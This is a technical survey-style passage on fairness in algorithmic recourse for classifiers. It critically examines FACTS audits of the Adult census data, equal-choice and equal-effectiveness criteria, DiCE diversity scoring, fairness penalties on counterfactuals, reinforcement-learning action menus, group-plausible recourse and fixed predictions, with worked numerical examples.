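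Kavouras and colleagues wanted a measure that does not use recourse costs, because those costs are hard to estimate. In their example, one action adds 100,000 to an employee's contracts and 5% to her efficiency, and another adds 5,000 to her contracts and 10% to her efficiency. One employee could be promoted only through the first action, while a colleague could use either. If the first action has the lower cost, both have the same recourse cost. Otherwise, the colleague has an advantage. Under equal choice, the first employee has one option and the colleague has two, whichever action has the lower cost.

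### The audit of the Adult data

Kavouras and colleagues tested FACTS on the Adult census data, where the favourable outcome was a prediction of high earnings. They trained a logistic regression on 70% of the data and audited it on the rest, where it rejected 10,205 people. FACTS grouped these people by combinations of feature values and kept each combination that covered at least 1% of the rejected men and 1% of the rejected women, which gave more than 12,000 overlapping subgroups. It drew its actions from combinations that were common among accepted people, and for each subgroup it used only actions that change the features defining that subgroup. Everyone in a subgroup starts from the same values of those features, so any mistake in the cost of an action affects both sexes equally.

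The paper highlights three subgroups, each ranked first for unfairness on a different criterion. They are never-married white people in their forties who live outside a family, married white clerical workers with full-time private-sector jobs, and sales workers in their forties. Each cell gives the gap, the disadvantaged sex and the subgroup's rank.

| Criterion | Never-married people | Clerical workers | Sales workers |
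|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effectiveness | 11 points, men (2,950th) | 0.04 points, women (10,063rd) | 32 points, women (275th) |
| Equal effectiveness within a budget of 5 | Fair | 5.6 points, women (2,806th) | 30 points, women (70th) |
| Equal choice, $\varphi$ = 70% | 1 action, men (6th) | 6 actions, women (1st) | Fair |
| Equal cost of reaching 30% | Fair | Fair | Infinite, women (1st) |
| Equal cost of reaching 70% | Infinite, men (1st) | 2, women (12th) | Fair |
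| Equal mean cost for those with recourse | Fair | 0.35, women (3,145th) | Fair |

The most worrying result is for sales workers. Moving into management would work for 40% of the men but only 7% of the women, and no other listed action has a higher success rate for either sex. The mean recourse cost shows no unfairness, because it is the same for the few women who can obtain recourse as for the men.

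This seems to have happened throughout the audit. Among the 10% of subgroups with the largest gaps in effectiveness, women were at a disadvantage in 1,040 and men in 39. When Kavouras and colleagues ranked subgroups by mean recourse cost instead, the split was 565 to 540. The most likely explanation is that the mean leaves out everyone without an effective action, and more of those people were women.

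The result for never-married people is much weaker. Getting married is the only action that meets the 70% standard for either sex, and it works for 70.49% of the women. No action works for 70% of the men, so their cost counts as infinite and the subgroup ties for first place with 300 others. With a standard of 71%, the women would have had no qualifying action either, and there would have been no gap. There is also no gap within a budget of 5, because the audit assigns marrying a cost of 10, with 5 for the change in marital status and 5 for the change in family relationship.

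"Get married" is bad advice for someone who wants a loan or a promotion, and it comes partly from the design of the audit. The subgroup's description includes only age, race, marital status and family relationship, so FACTS did not check whether a better job would have worked for these men. Kavouras and colleagues present their costs as only indicative, and some are odd. For example, changing one's native country has a cost of 4, which is lower than the cost of changing one's marital status. Like the counterfactuals of Wachter and colleagues that changed law students' race, the finding is more useful as evidence about the classifier, because it shows how heavily the predictions depend on marriage.

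With so many subgroups, some would show large gaps by chance. Kavouras and colleagues therefore describe FACTS as a guide to which subgroups need closer study, and recommend running it with different settings and as many criteria as possible.

### What equal choice counts

The clerical workers rank first on equal choice because eight actions work for at least 70% of the men and only two for at least 70% of the women. The men's actions all involve a new occupation (management in five, a profession in two and sales in one) and otherwise differ in working hours and whether the man becomes self-employed. Both of the women's actions involve becoming a self-employed manager and working longer hours, and they differ only in how much longer.

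Women have a real disadvantage here, since a man can qualify as a manager without also becoming self-employed. On the audit's scale, the minimum cost of a qualifying action is 8 for women and 6 for men. But a gap of six actions makes one extra step look like a shortage of opportunities. The gap also depends heavily on the required success rate. Seven of the men's eight actions work for exactly 70% of them, so with a standard of 71% the men would have one action and the women two, and the classifier would count as unfair to men under equal choice.

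The count can also include options that nobody would want. In a separate audit by race, Kavouras and colleagues found 13 actions that worked for at least 30% of a white subgroup of unmarried private-sector employees, and three that did so for its non-white counterpart. All of these actions include getting married, and nine of the 13 include getting older. Marriage alone works for 40% of the white employees. Marriage plus a job in local government requires more and works for only 36%, but it still counts as an additional choice.

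The number of options also depends on how the auditor divides up the features. FACTS sorts numerical values into ranges, so halving the width of the salary ranges would roughly double the number of possible raises without giving anyone a new opportunity. Fragkathoulas and colleagues propose a measure based on the smallest number of counterfactuals that covers everyone in a group, which duplicates cannot inflate. However, it measures how simple the advice to a group could be rather than how much choice its members have, and a group that needs only one counterfactual may have no choice.

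Ignoring how difficult actions are creates a different problem. Suppose that most rejected residents could get a loan by repaying £500 or by earning £1,000 more, while most newcomers would have to double their income or buy a house. Each group has two actions, so the bank satisfies equal choice. Kavouras and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion treats all actions as equivalent, but this amounts to assuming that they are all equally difficult. A bank could instead count only the actions within most people's reach. It would need a rough judgement about what is realistic, which is easier to defend than an exact measure of every action's difficulty.

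Equal choice can also miss people whom no action helps. Suppose three actions each work for six of the ten people in a group. If all three work for the same six, the other four have no recourse, but if they work for different sets of six, all ten may have some. The number of effective actions is three in both cases, so an auditor also needs to measure micro-effectiveness.

Finally, groups can be equal because nobody has any recourse. When Kavouras and colleagues audited a boosted-tree model, the same never-married subgroup had no qualifying action for either sex, and FACTS reported "No bias". Ezzeddine and colleagues avoid this by requiring at least one action per group for equal choice, and they allow a small tolerance for equal effectiveness. Equal effectiveness has the same weakness, since two groups with success rates of 0% also count as equal.

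### Equal success as a training requirement

An audit leaves the classifier as it is. *Equal Improvability* instead makes equal success within a budget part of training. In symbols, its criterion is that

$$P\left(\max_{\mu(\Delta x) \le \delta} f(x + \Delta x) \ge \tau \;\middle|\; f(x) < \tau,\ G = g\right)$$

must be the same for every group $g$. Here $\Delta x$ is a change to a person's features, $\mu$ measures the effort it takes and $\delta$ is the most effort anyone can make. There is no list of candidate actions, because the maximum covers every permitted change within the limit.

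The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) presents it alongside bounded-effort fairness, the version that averages over the whole group.

*Equal Improvability* permits fewer kinds of changes than FACTS. People can change their marital status, but the paper does not count this as effort because marital status does not affect whether they are qualified. Under that rule, the never-married people in the Adult audit would have had no action left, because they cannot improve the other features in their description.

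Training minimises a weighted sum of prediction error and unfairness. At each round, the program finds the best change within the limit for every rejected person, then adjusts the classifier to reduce both its errors and the differences between groups that remain after those changes. The paper tries three ways of measuring the differences. These are the results for logistic regression with the one that compares how far each group still is from acceptance, where the gap is the largest difference between one group's success rate and the overall rate:

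| Data | Groups | Error, ordinary training | Error, fair training | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, fair training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Two invented groups | 22.1% | 24.6% | 11.7 points | 0.2 points |
| German credit | Over 30 and younger | 22.0% | 23.7% | 4.1 points | 1.5 points |
| California incomes | Men and women | 18.4% | 19.3% | 3.1 points | 0.6 points |

The method clearly works on the simulated data, but the gaps in the real data were small to begin with, and the German test set had only 200 people, some of whom the classifier accepted and who therefore needed no recourse. A larger neural network trained on the German data had a gap of 1.5 points for the people it was trained on and 4.7 points for new people. The paper reports no overfitting here, but 4.7 points is no better than the gap with ordinary logistic regression.

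The effort limit is also crude. In the German experiment, people could move up at most one level in each of four attributes: job skill, savings, checking account and housing. An unskilled worker, for example, could become skilled but not highly qualified. If the experiment measured effort by the largest single change, as in the paper's illustrations, moving up a level in all four would count as no harder than moving up in one. The limit is also the same for everyone, including people like Tom whose parents would pay.

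The paper's main argument for a limit is that averages are too sensitive to extreme cases. Adding one person with a very high recourse cost $M$ to a group of $n$ can raise the group's average by roughly $M/n$, but it changes the success rate by at most about $1/n$. In a simulation, the researchers added a cluster of distant outliers to one group and retrained two classifiers. On the original population, the gap in success rates rose from 0.5 to 34.8 points for the classifier trained to equalise average costs, and from 0.1 to 1.7 points for the one trained for equal improvability.

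The two criteria are sometimes compatible. The paper proves that if two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a classifier with a separate threshold for each group that satisfies equal improvability also equalises average costs. A classifier can satisfy one criterion without the other when the groups' cost distributions have different shapes, as in the promotion example.

Resistance to extreme values is useful when those values are errors in the data, but the recourse cost of 6 for the employee in group B may be accurate. With a limit of 2, the company could change its classifier so that her cost rose to 12, and the measure of equal improvability would stay the same.

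## Generating diverse counterfactuals that are fair across groups

A lender can change the advice it gives without changing its classifier. It could offer each rejected person a varied set of options, or try to make the advice equally difficult to follow for every group. Ezzeddine and colleagues attempt both with one short list of actions that everybody shares.

### Why several options might help

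Suppose the only advice Maya's bank gives her is to raise her pay to £36,000 and repay £3,000 of debt. If her employer has frozen pay, she can't follow it, and the bank hasn't told her that clearing the whole debt would also have worked. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, argue that people shown a varied set of counterfactuals are more likely to find at least one they can act on. They drew partly on research that had found benefits in showing people varied results in search engines and recommendation systems.

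Varied recommendations could also narrow a gap between groups. If a bank always recommends repaying card debt, and most newcomers have little debt but could earn more, adding an option to raise income will help newcomers most. However, a long list of options may be harder to choose from. Mothilal and colleagues raise this "choice overload" but leave it, along with tests on real users, to future work.

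### How DiCE scores diversity

Their method, DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), searches for a whole set of counterfactuals at once and needs a number for how varied the set is. It builds a table of similarities, $K$, in which the entry for two counterfactuals is 1/(1 + distance), and takes the determinant. For two counterfactuals at distance $d$ from each other,

$$\det K = \det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \frac{1}{1+d} \\ \frac{1}{1+d} & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - \frac{1}{(1+d)^2}$$

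Two identical counterfactuals have a distance of 0 and score 0. At a distance of 1 they score 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, and at a distance of 3 they score 0.94, so moving them further apart soon adds little to the score. In a larger set, a single duplicate brings the score down to 0, however different the other options are.

Diversity alone would reward extreme suggestions, so DiCE balances it against closeness to the person. It looks for the $k$ counterfactuals $c_1, \dots, c_k$ that minimise

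$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \text{loss}(f(c_i)) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i} d(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det K$$

The first term penalizes counterfactuals that the classifier would reject or only narrowly accept. The second is the average distance between the counterfactuals and the person, and the third rewards diversity. Mothilal and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 0.5 and $\lambda_2$ to 1 after trying various values.

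Here is how two pairs of options for Maya would score under her bank's distance measure. All four options bring her to exactly 60 points, so the first term is the same for both pairs.

| Pair of options | Average distance from Maya | Diversity | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history of 5 years; age 28 | 0.75 | 0.84 | −0.47 |
| Income £36,000 and debt £3,000; no debt | 1.88 | 0.87 | 0.07 |

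The search would rank the first pair higher because it is nearly as diverse as the second and much closer to her, even though she cannot act on it. DiCE lets users hold features fixed, and the result depends heavily on whether they do.

In one published example, a classifier predicts a low income for a single woman of 22 who has finished high school and works 45 hours a week in a service job. DiCE's four counterfactuals are a married man of 65 with a master's degree, a self-employed person of 34 with a doctorate, a married office worker of 47, and a married person with a professional degree who works 57 hours a week. The set is diverse, but nearly 80% of the counterfactuals generated on the same census data changed the person's education, and more than a third of those were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without increasing the person's age. Mothilal and colleagues propose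 filtering out such cases afterwards.

### Varied options and useful ones

DiCE averages distance over the whole set, but a person will carry out only one of the options. Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions*, therefore judge a set by its cheapest member. Since the lender doesn't know what each person finds easy, their method draws many possible cost functions $C_1, \dots, C_M$ at random and picks the set $S$ that minimises

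$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \min_{s \in S} C_m(x, s)$$

Suppose Maya finds it either easy to get a raise and hard to save, or the reverse, and the bank can't tell which. The easy plan would take her 1 unit of effort and the hard one 4. If the bank offers both plans, her easiest option takes 1 unit in either case. If it offers two versions of the raise, her easiest option takes an average of (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 units, assuming the two cases are equally likely. Offering different plans therefore helps when people's preferences might differ, but a third option that nobody would find easy adds nothing.

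Yadav and colleagues tested this on simulated users, each with a random set of features they were willing to change and hidden costs for changing them. A user counted as satisfied if at least one of ten options had a cost below a set limit. With the same basic search program, optimising for diversity satisfied 0% of users, compared with 10% for closeness and 50% for expected cost. The comparison favours their own method, because the hidden costs came from the same distribution as the costs the method sampled. The result is still strong evidence against treating diversity as a goal in itself, since the most diverse sets gave only 7.6% of users any option they were willing to carry out.

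The results by sex are more troubling because, on the census data, DiCE gave a usable option to 15.6% of the simulated men and none of the women. The best version of the cost-based method gave one to 80.2% of each sex. Human judges preferred the cost-based method's advice in 57% of cases and that of Ustun and colleagues' method in 25%, but they were imagining themselves as users with stated preferences.

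A more recent approach gets variety without rewarding it. Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, turn the possible recourses for one person into a probability distribution and sample from it:

1. Learn the distribution of feature values among people who had the favourable outcome in the training data.
2. Multiply each point's probability by $e^{-(\delta D + \nu N)}$, where $D$ is its distance from the rejected person and $N$ is the number of features changed.
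3. Rule out points that change a fixed feature or move a feature in an impossible direction.
4. Draw 10,000 samples and throw away any that the classifier would reject or that break a known causal rule.
5. Group the remaining samples into clusters and show the person the most central member of each.

If $\delta$ and $\nu$ are both 1, the probability of a one-feature change at distance 1 is multiplied by $e^{-2}$, and that of a two-feature change at distance 2 by $e^{-4}$. If the two changes were originally equally likely, the smaller one is now about seven times as likely as the larger one.

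On the census data, any two of DiCE's options differed on average in 62% of their features, compared with 27% for the new sampling method. But only 43% of DiCE's options respected the limits on what people can change, and only 60% of people received at least one option that was valid and feasible. The sampling method gave everyone at least one. Sabu and colleagues also counted how many different combinations of features each set of counterfactuals required changing. A third method, LiCE, returned ten counterfactuals per person on these data, and all ten changed the same features. These figures are averages over everyone, so they could hide a difference between groups.

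### Making the advice equally difficult

None of these methods compares groups while generating advice. Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Explain it in the Same Way!*, do so by adding a penalty to the usual search. They call a set of counterfactuals fair if its complexity, which they measure by distance, is about the same on average in both groups. Their program first finds the nearest counterfactuals for a sample of people and notes which group has the higher average cost. For each new person it draws one cost, $z$, at random from that group, then solves

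$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') + C_0\,\text{loss}(f(x')) + C_1 \max(0,\; z - d(x, x'))$$

The last term penalises counterfactuals at a distance less than $z$ from the person. (The accompanying text describes a penalty for greater distances, but the results fit the formula.) Suppose someone's nearest counterfactual is at distance 2 and the program draws $z = 5$. If $C_1$ is greater than 1, the search does better by moving out to distance 5. If the program draws $z = 1$, the person keeps the counterfactual at distance 2. In effect, everyone gets the larger of their own distance and a random distance from the worse-off group. The groups' averages move closer together because nearly everyone's advice becomes harder to follow, including the worse-off group's.

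The table gives median costs for three of the nine combinations of dataset and classifier that Artelt and Hammer tested.

| Data | Classifier | Usual costs | Costs with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates in US communities | Decision tree | 1.52 and 1.06 | 1.61 and 1.52 |
| Crime rates in US communities | Naive Bayes | 7.06 and 5.47 | 7.21 and 8.16 |
| Law-school admissions | Logistic regression | 1.80 and 1.81 | 2.60 and 2.63 |

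In the first row, the gap fell from 0.46 to 0.09, almost entirely because the better-off group's cost rose. In the second, the group that had the lower cost ended up with the higher one. In the third, the gap was already small, but both groups' costs rose by more than 40%. Costs rose for both groups in all nine combinations. When the search could suggest only records from the training data, costs rose in most cases.

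Gupta and colleagues rejected this remedy, arguing that people could ignore the advice and take the easier route. But someone who trusts the bank's letter won't know that an easier route exists, so they would do more than they needed to without helping anyone in the other group. *Explain it in the Same Way!* identifies a real wrong, since a bank shouldn't tell women they need a large raise when a small one would do. Where that happens, though, the bank can correct the women's advice and leave the men's alone. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* found that gaps between groups depend on the generator, and it lists as an open problem how to equalise counterfactuals without penalising the better-off group.

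### One menu for everyone

Ezzeddine and colleagues give every rejected person the same menu of at most five actions. They generate the menu with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries moves, receives a numerical reward for each result and gradually chooses higher-reward moves more often.

The program's "state" is the current menu, written as a row of numbers. With three actions and two features that people may change, say income and credit score, the row has six numbers, one for each feature in each action. At every step the program changes one number, for example raising the income figure in the second action from +$2,000 to +$3,000. It then applies each action to each rejected person's record, checks which of the altered records the classifier would accept, and calculates the reward. The search stops once the menu meets preset targets.

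The reward depends on which kind of fairness the designer wants. For equal effectiveness, where similar shares of both groups can obtain recourse, it is

$$R_{\text{eff}} = C_0\,\frac{s_1 + s_2}{2} + C_1 n - C_2\,|s_1 - s_2| - C_3 d$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two groups' success rates, $n$ is the number of actions on the menu that are of real use, and $d$ is the average distance people have to move. For equal choice it is

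$$R_{\text{choice}} = C_0 k_1 + C_1 k_2 - C_2\,|k_1 - k_2| - C_3 n - C_4 d$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of actions that work for each group. A hybrid version adds the two rewards together.

Ezzeddine and colleagues gave the terms equal weight, so the program can favor a menu that helps fewer people, a consequence the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose one menu works for 90% of residents and 80% of newcomers, another works for 80% of both, and the two have the same distance and number of useful actions. On the success-rate terms, the first menu scores 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 and the second scores 0.80 − 0 = 0.80. The program would choose the second, which takes recourse away from a tenth of residents without improving the newcomers' success rate. In general, when $s_1$ is the higher rate, the two terms add up to $1.5 s_2 - 0.5 s_1$, so raising $s_1$ alone lowers the reward.

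The reward for equal choice avoids this problem. With equal weights, $k_1 + k_2 - |k_1 - k_2|$ is twice the smaller number, so a menu with five actions for one group and three for the other gets the same reward as one with three for each. The paper describes the next term as a way of encouraging variety, but the term subtracts the number of useful actions. Since $R_{\text{eff}}$ adds the same number, the two cancel in the hybrid version if all the weights are equal.

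The experiments compared four settings:

- **Individual equal effectiveness:** each person picks the closest action that works for them, and the program compares how many people in each group have one.
- **Group equal effectiveness:** the program looks for a single action that works for at least 75% of both groups.
- **Group equal choice:** both groups must have the same number of actions that work for more than 60% of people, and at least one.
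- **Hybrid:** the menu has to meet the first and third aims together.

Ezzeddine and colleagues describe individual fairness as giving similar people similar advice, but no term in the reward measures this. A shared menu still provides some of it, because two people with the same finances see the same options. This would prevent the unfairness in their example, where a bank tells one applicant to earn more and a similar applicant to find a co-signer.

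### How the menus performed

The tests used three datasets. Adult has 48,842 census records, grouped by race. SSL has 398,582 criminal-justice records, grouped by sex, from which the classifier predicts a risk score. The Alzheimer's data cover 2,149 people, also grouped by sex, and the favourable outcome is a prediction that the person will not develop the disease. The table shows each group's success rate when the program made one menu for the whole dataset.

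| Setting | Alzheimer's | Adult | SSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual equal effectiveness | 87% and 83% | 100% and 100% | 98% and 94% |
| Group equal effectiveness | 76% and 79% | 100% and 100% | 98% and 94% |
| Group equal choice | 61.6% and 61.1% | 97.5% and 98.5% | 98% and 92% |
| Hybrid | 85% and 86% | 99% and 100% | 98% and 92% |

The gaps between groups range from 0 to 6 percentage points. On the Alzheimer's dataset, equal choice has the smallest gap, half a point, but also the lowest success rates. About 39% of each group has no action that works, by the paper's definition of success. The hybrid menu has much higher success rates there, with a gap of one point. It makes little or no difference on Adult and SSL, so the paper's case for hybrid fairness depends mostly on the Alzheimer's results.

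Ezzeddine and colleagues also divided the rejected people in each dataset into three clusters with similar features and made a separate menu for each cluster. The gaps in success rate within clusters ranged from 0 to 11.1 points. The two widest were in the Alzheimer's data under equal choice, where the success rates were 79.4% and 90.5% in one cluster and 77.8% and 68.4% in another. These gaps run in opposite directions, so they would largely cancel in an average over the clusters.

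The Alzheimer's figures seem to come from small numbers of people. The percentages are consistent with groups of 86 and 72 people, and the 11.1-point gap is consistent with 27 successes out of 34 against 19 out of 21, so four more successes among the 34 would have closed it. By the same reckoning, the 4-point gap under individual equal effectiveness is compatible with a true difference anywhere from 15 points in the same direction to 7 points in the other. The program also appears to have built and tested its menus on the same people, so later applicants could fare differently, as they did with Gupta and colleagues' training method.

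Both groups had the same number of working actions in every test of equal choice and of the hybrid. Equal numbers were one of the conditions for stopping the search, so this result shows that a menu meeting that condition could be found. In the Alzheimer's data, there were three such actions for the whole dataset, and three, two and three for the clusters. Each person sees only the menu for their own cluster, so people in the second cluster had two options instead of the three on the menu for the whole dataset. Ezzeddine and colleagues conclude that clustering increases the recourse options to eight, but they get that figure by adding up the options for all the clusters.

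### Shared menus and individual advice

Ezzeddine and colleagues compared fair sets of counterfactuals with those from two ordinary methods: DiCE, restricted to the same features and producing five counterfactuals per person, and NiCE, which starts from the nearest accepted person. On the Adult and Alzheimer's data, both ordinary methods found a valid counterfactual for everyone in both groups. On SSL, NiCE again did so, while DiCE found one for 91.5% of one group and 95.9% of the other.

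So on two of the three datasets, methods with no fairness goal had already made the success rates equal, at the highest possible level. The hybrid menu reached 85% and 86% of the two groups in the Alzheimer's data, or 96.5% and 98.6% with separate menus for the clusters. A few fixed actions can't suit everyone, whereas an individual search can fit the change to the person. (DiCE does much worse in the tests by Yadav and by Sabu and their colleagues, but those counted an option only if it also respected the simulated user's preferences or rules about which changes are possible.)

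On Adult and the Alzheimer's data, the hybrid menus required smaller changes than DiCE or NiCE. In the Alzheimer's data, the average distance was about 0.2 for the hybrid menus, 0.37 for DiCE and 0.41 for NiCE. DiCE generated its changes by random sampling in this experiment, which may explain part of the difference. On SSL, however, the hybrid menus required larger changes than either method. The two groups' average distances were 0.28 and 0.26, compared with 0.21 and 0.23 for DiCE and 0.05 and 0.10 for NiCE.

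A shared menu is also easier to audit, an advantage that none of these figures measure. A bank can publish the menu, so anyone can check that newcomers and residents receive the same offer. With individual letters, an auditor would have to collect thousands of them to find out whether the bank asks more of one group.

The drawback is that a fixed amount can be more than an applicant needs. If the menu at Maya's bank contains "repay £6,000", that is exactly what she needs at a threshold of 60. But an applicant with 58 points would need to repay only £1,000, a sixth of the amount on the menu. A bank could instead publish a set of routes and work out how far along a route each applicant has to go. This would keep most of the openness without asking anyone to do more than necessary.

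### Does a fair menu secure fair opportunity?

Ezzeddine and colleagues' experiments support the claim that, for the rejected people studied, a short menu of counterfactuals can usually produce similar success rates in two groups, where success means that the classifier would accept an edited record. This is narrower than their conclusion that the method guarantees actionable recourse without introducing systematic bias.

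Part of that similarity may come from the classifiers, which Ezzeddine and colleagues trained to treat the groups alike before generating any advice. True and false positive rates then differed by at most 4 percentage points between groups, and acceptance rates by at most 8. They reasonably wanted to avoid "fairwashing", the use of explanations to make an unfair model look fair. Popoola and Sheppard likewise insist that fair explanations do not establish that a model is fair. But training the classifiers this way means the experiments don't show how the menus would perform with a biased classifier, where they would be needed most. Ezzeddine and colleagues also didn't run the same search without its fairness terms, so it is hard to say how much those terms contributed.

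Groups with similar success rates can also have unequal distances. In the comparison with other methods on SSL, the individual setting worked for 92.1% of one group and 91.8% of the other, but the second group's average distance was 46% greater (0.136 against 0.093). Ezzeddine and colleagues describe the differences in distance between groups as small, which is true on the scale from 0 to 1.

That scale is a poor guide to effort in any case. It uses Gower distance, which divides each change in a numerical feature by that feature's range, then averages over all features. In the Adult dataset, weekly hours range from 1 to 99 and capital gains from $0 to $99,999. Working ten more hours a week therefore counts as about the same amount of change as making an extra $10,000 from selling assets, even for someone with no assets to sell.

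The most serious doubt is whether the paper's "actionable" counterfactuals give people something they can act on. In the paper, a counterfactual is actionable if it changes only features that the designer has put on an approved list. For Adult, the list contains working hours, education and capital gains. For the Alzheimer's data, it contains a functional assessment, which measures how well people manage daily activities, and the score on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking. Ezzeddine and colleagues say that treatment can improve these indicators. But telling a patient that the prediction would change if they scored higher on a memory test doesn't give them an action to take, just as telling an applicant to raise their credit score doesn't.

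For SSL, the actionable features include the trend in a person's criminal activity and their age at their latest arrest. Policy or rehabilitation programmes could influence both, according to the paper. But someone already on the SSL can raise their age at latest arrest only by being arrested again. An action on this feature can still raise both groups' success rates to well over 90% and keep them equal, because the program only needs to edit the record and rerun the classifier. Nobody in any of the three experiments received the advice or tried to follow it.

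## When the same advice is harder for some groups to follow

A bank rejects a single parent who works 32 hours a week and tells her that 40 would get her the loan. Working hours count as a feature that people can change, and the increase is small, but she has nobody to look after her children for the extra time. *Providing Fair Recourse over Plausible Groups* (Yetukuri, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show how recourse can depend on characteristics that a model leaves out. If the bank's model doesn't record who is a single parent, she gets the same advice as a similar applicant with no children.

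Most methods define actionability feature by feature. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, for example, holds demographic traits fixed and treats the remaining features as "modifiable financial behaviors". This rules out advice to change one's age, but it treats working hours, income and education as modifiable for everyone.

### From feature values to actions

A counterfactual gives a target value and leaves the person to work out how to reach it. "Increase your income" could mean changing jobs, waiting for a raise or working longer hours, as Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. Suppose a lender scores both income and length of employment. An applicant who takes a better-paid job resets their length of employment to zero and may fall short again. One who waits for a raise gains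 on both features and may need a smaller raise than the explanation suggests. Both applicants may be unaware that length of employment counts, because the explanation lists only what has to change.

Distance doesn't show which changes are easier for an applicant to make. The usual scaling depends on the spread of values in the lender's data, so one lender might treat a year in a job as equal to $5,000 of income and another might treat it as equal to $10,000. Neither figure reflects the applicant's circumstances. She may be planning to change jobs for better health insurance, and staying would mean giving up a benefit that the lender can't see. Barocas and colleagues made these points in 2019, but *RecourseBench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing recourse methods, still uses straight-line distance to measure overall cost.

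*Follow the Herd* (2026) estimates cost from what people actually do. A change counts as cheap if people in the same position often make it:

$$\text{cost}(x' \mid x) \propto -\log p(x' \mid x)$$

Here $p(x' \mid x)$ is the probability that someone with features $x$ moves to $x'$. Suppose half of the childless people who work 32 hours go on to work 40, but only a fifth of the single parents do. With natural logarithms, the cost is 0.69 for the first group and 1.61 for the second. If the groups are the same size, 35% of people overall make the change, so a lender that doesn't record parenthood would assign everyone a cost of 1.05 and find no gap. The formula also assigns a high cost to changes that people could easily make but don't want to.

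### Advice modelled on a person's own group

Yetukuri and colleagues suggest steering rejected people towards the accepted members of their own group. Their method sorts each group's accepted members into clusters of similar people. It then scores a counterfactual $x'$ for someone in group $g$ by how near it lies to a large cluster:

$$\text{plaus}(x', g) = \max_i \; \text{coverage}(S_g^{(i)}) \times \text{similarity}(x', S_g^{(i)})$$

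The coverage of a cluster $S_g^{(i)}$ is its share of the group's accepted members. In the paper's example, similarity is 1 divided by distance. Suppose two clusters contain 25% and 75% of the accepted single parents. A counterfactual at a distance of 0.25 from the large cluster and 0.75 from the small one scores 0.75/0.25 = 3. With the distances reversed, it scores 1. The search therefore favours profiles that many accepted single parents already have.

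A classifier has "plausibility bias" if the average score differs between groups. Yetukuri and colleagues train the classifier to minimise its errors while keeping this difference small. During training, they replace the scores with a simpler quantity, the average distance between each group's rejected and accepted members. It isn't clear how this distance influences the classifier, because the paper defines "rejected" and "accepted" by outcomes in the training data, which don't depend on the classifier.

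They tested the method on men and women in the Adult census data, using two types of model, five recourse methods and 500 rejected people. Under ordinary training, women's advice tended to be less plausible than men's. The new training narrowed this gap. Accuracy changed by only 0.6 percentage points, rising for one model and falling for the other. For the neural network, one recourse method found an action for 76% of people, up from 51%.

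Other results are less encouraging. The average distance people had to move rose in seven of the ten combinations of model and recourse method. Many recommendations also remained impossible. With the neural network, recommendations from a method called FACE broke an average of 4.8 constraints per person before the change and 4.7 afterwards.

The experiment compares groups by sex, which the census records. A lender could not do the same for single parents unless it knew which applicants were single parents. Copying accepted members of the same group can also preserve old barriers. If most accepted women work in a few occupations, the method will steer other women towards those occupations. Yetukuri and colleagues warn that a careless choice of groups could lead to discrimination, and that advice that is plausible for a group may be impossible for one of its members. They suppose that a single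 parent would be more likely to consider a second, remote job than longer hours, but a second job would exhaust some single parents.

### Equal choice without an equal chance

Offering several options seems to avoid the problem, since at least one will probably suit each person. Suppose a lender offers two groups the same three actions, and the classifier would accept anyone who completed any one of them. Each group then has three actions that work, so the lender satisfies equal choice for recourse.

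But suppose that each action is feasible with probability 0.5 for people in the first group and 0.2 for people in the second. If the actions are independent, the chance that a person can carry out at least one of $n$ is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With three actions, the chance that at least one is feasible is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% in the first group and 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% in the second. The last column of the table shows the case where half of the second group has no spare time for any action and each action is feasible with probability 0.4 for the other half, so the average for each action is still 0.2.

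| Actions offered | First group | Second group | Second group, half with no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 75% | 36% | 32% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 48.8% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 67.2% | 46.1% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 89.3% | 49.7% |

Adding actions helps both groups, but going from one action to three widens the gap between them from 30 to 39 percentage points. The second group needs ten actions to match the first group's chance with three. If half of its members have no time for any of the actions, even an endless list can't help more than half the group. With a milder shared obstacle, where each action is feasible with probability 0.1 for half of the second group and 0.3 for the other half, the group needs 14 actions instead of ten.

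An audit that only edits records and reruns the classifier would miss this inequality, because every action works for both groups once somebody completes it. Lenders also have reasons to keep lists of options short. Barocas and colleagues warn that a large and varied set could let someone reconstruct the model, which would worry a firm that wants to protect its intellectual property or prevent gaming.

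### Predictions that no action can change

Some people have no effective action at all, even if they have unlimited time and money. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, give an example with two features, age and savings. The most accurate classifier follows the majority in each row:

| Applicants | Would not repay | Would repay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60, savings below 60,000 | 40 | 10 | Reject |
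| Under 60, savings of 60,000 or more | 10 | 30 | Accept |
| 60 or over, savings below 60,000 | 20 | 10 | Reject |
| 60 or over, savings of 60,000 or more | 30 | 10 | Reject |

People in both age groups can save, so any list of actionable features would include savings. But saving changes the decision only for applicants under 60. All 70 older applicants are rejected whatever they do, including the 20 who would repay.

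*Prediction without Preclusion* calls these fixed predictions and finds them by constructing a person's "reachable set", which contains every combination of feature values that the person could attain:

1. Write down the rules for what people can change. Some concern a single feature, such as a number of accounts that must be whole. Others link features, so that two more years of credit history also add two years to a person's age.
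2. Have a solver find the smallest change that obeys the rules. Store the result, forbid that change and repeat until no permitted changes remain.
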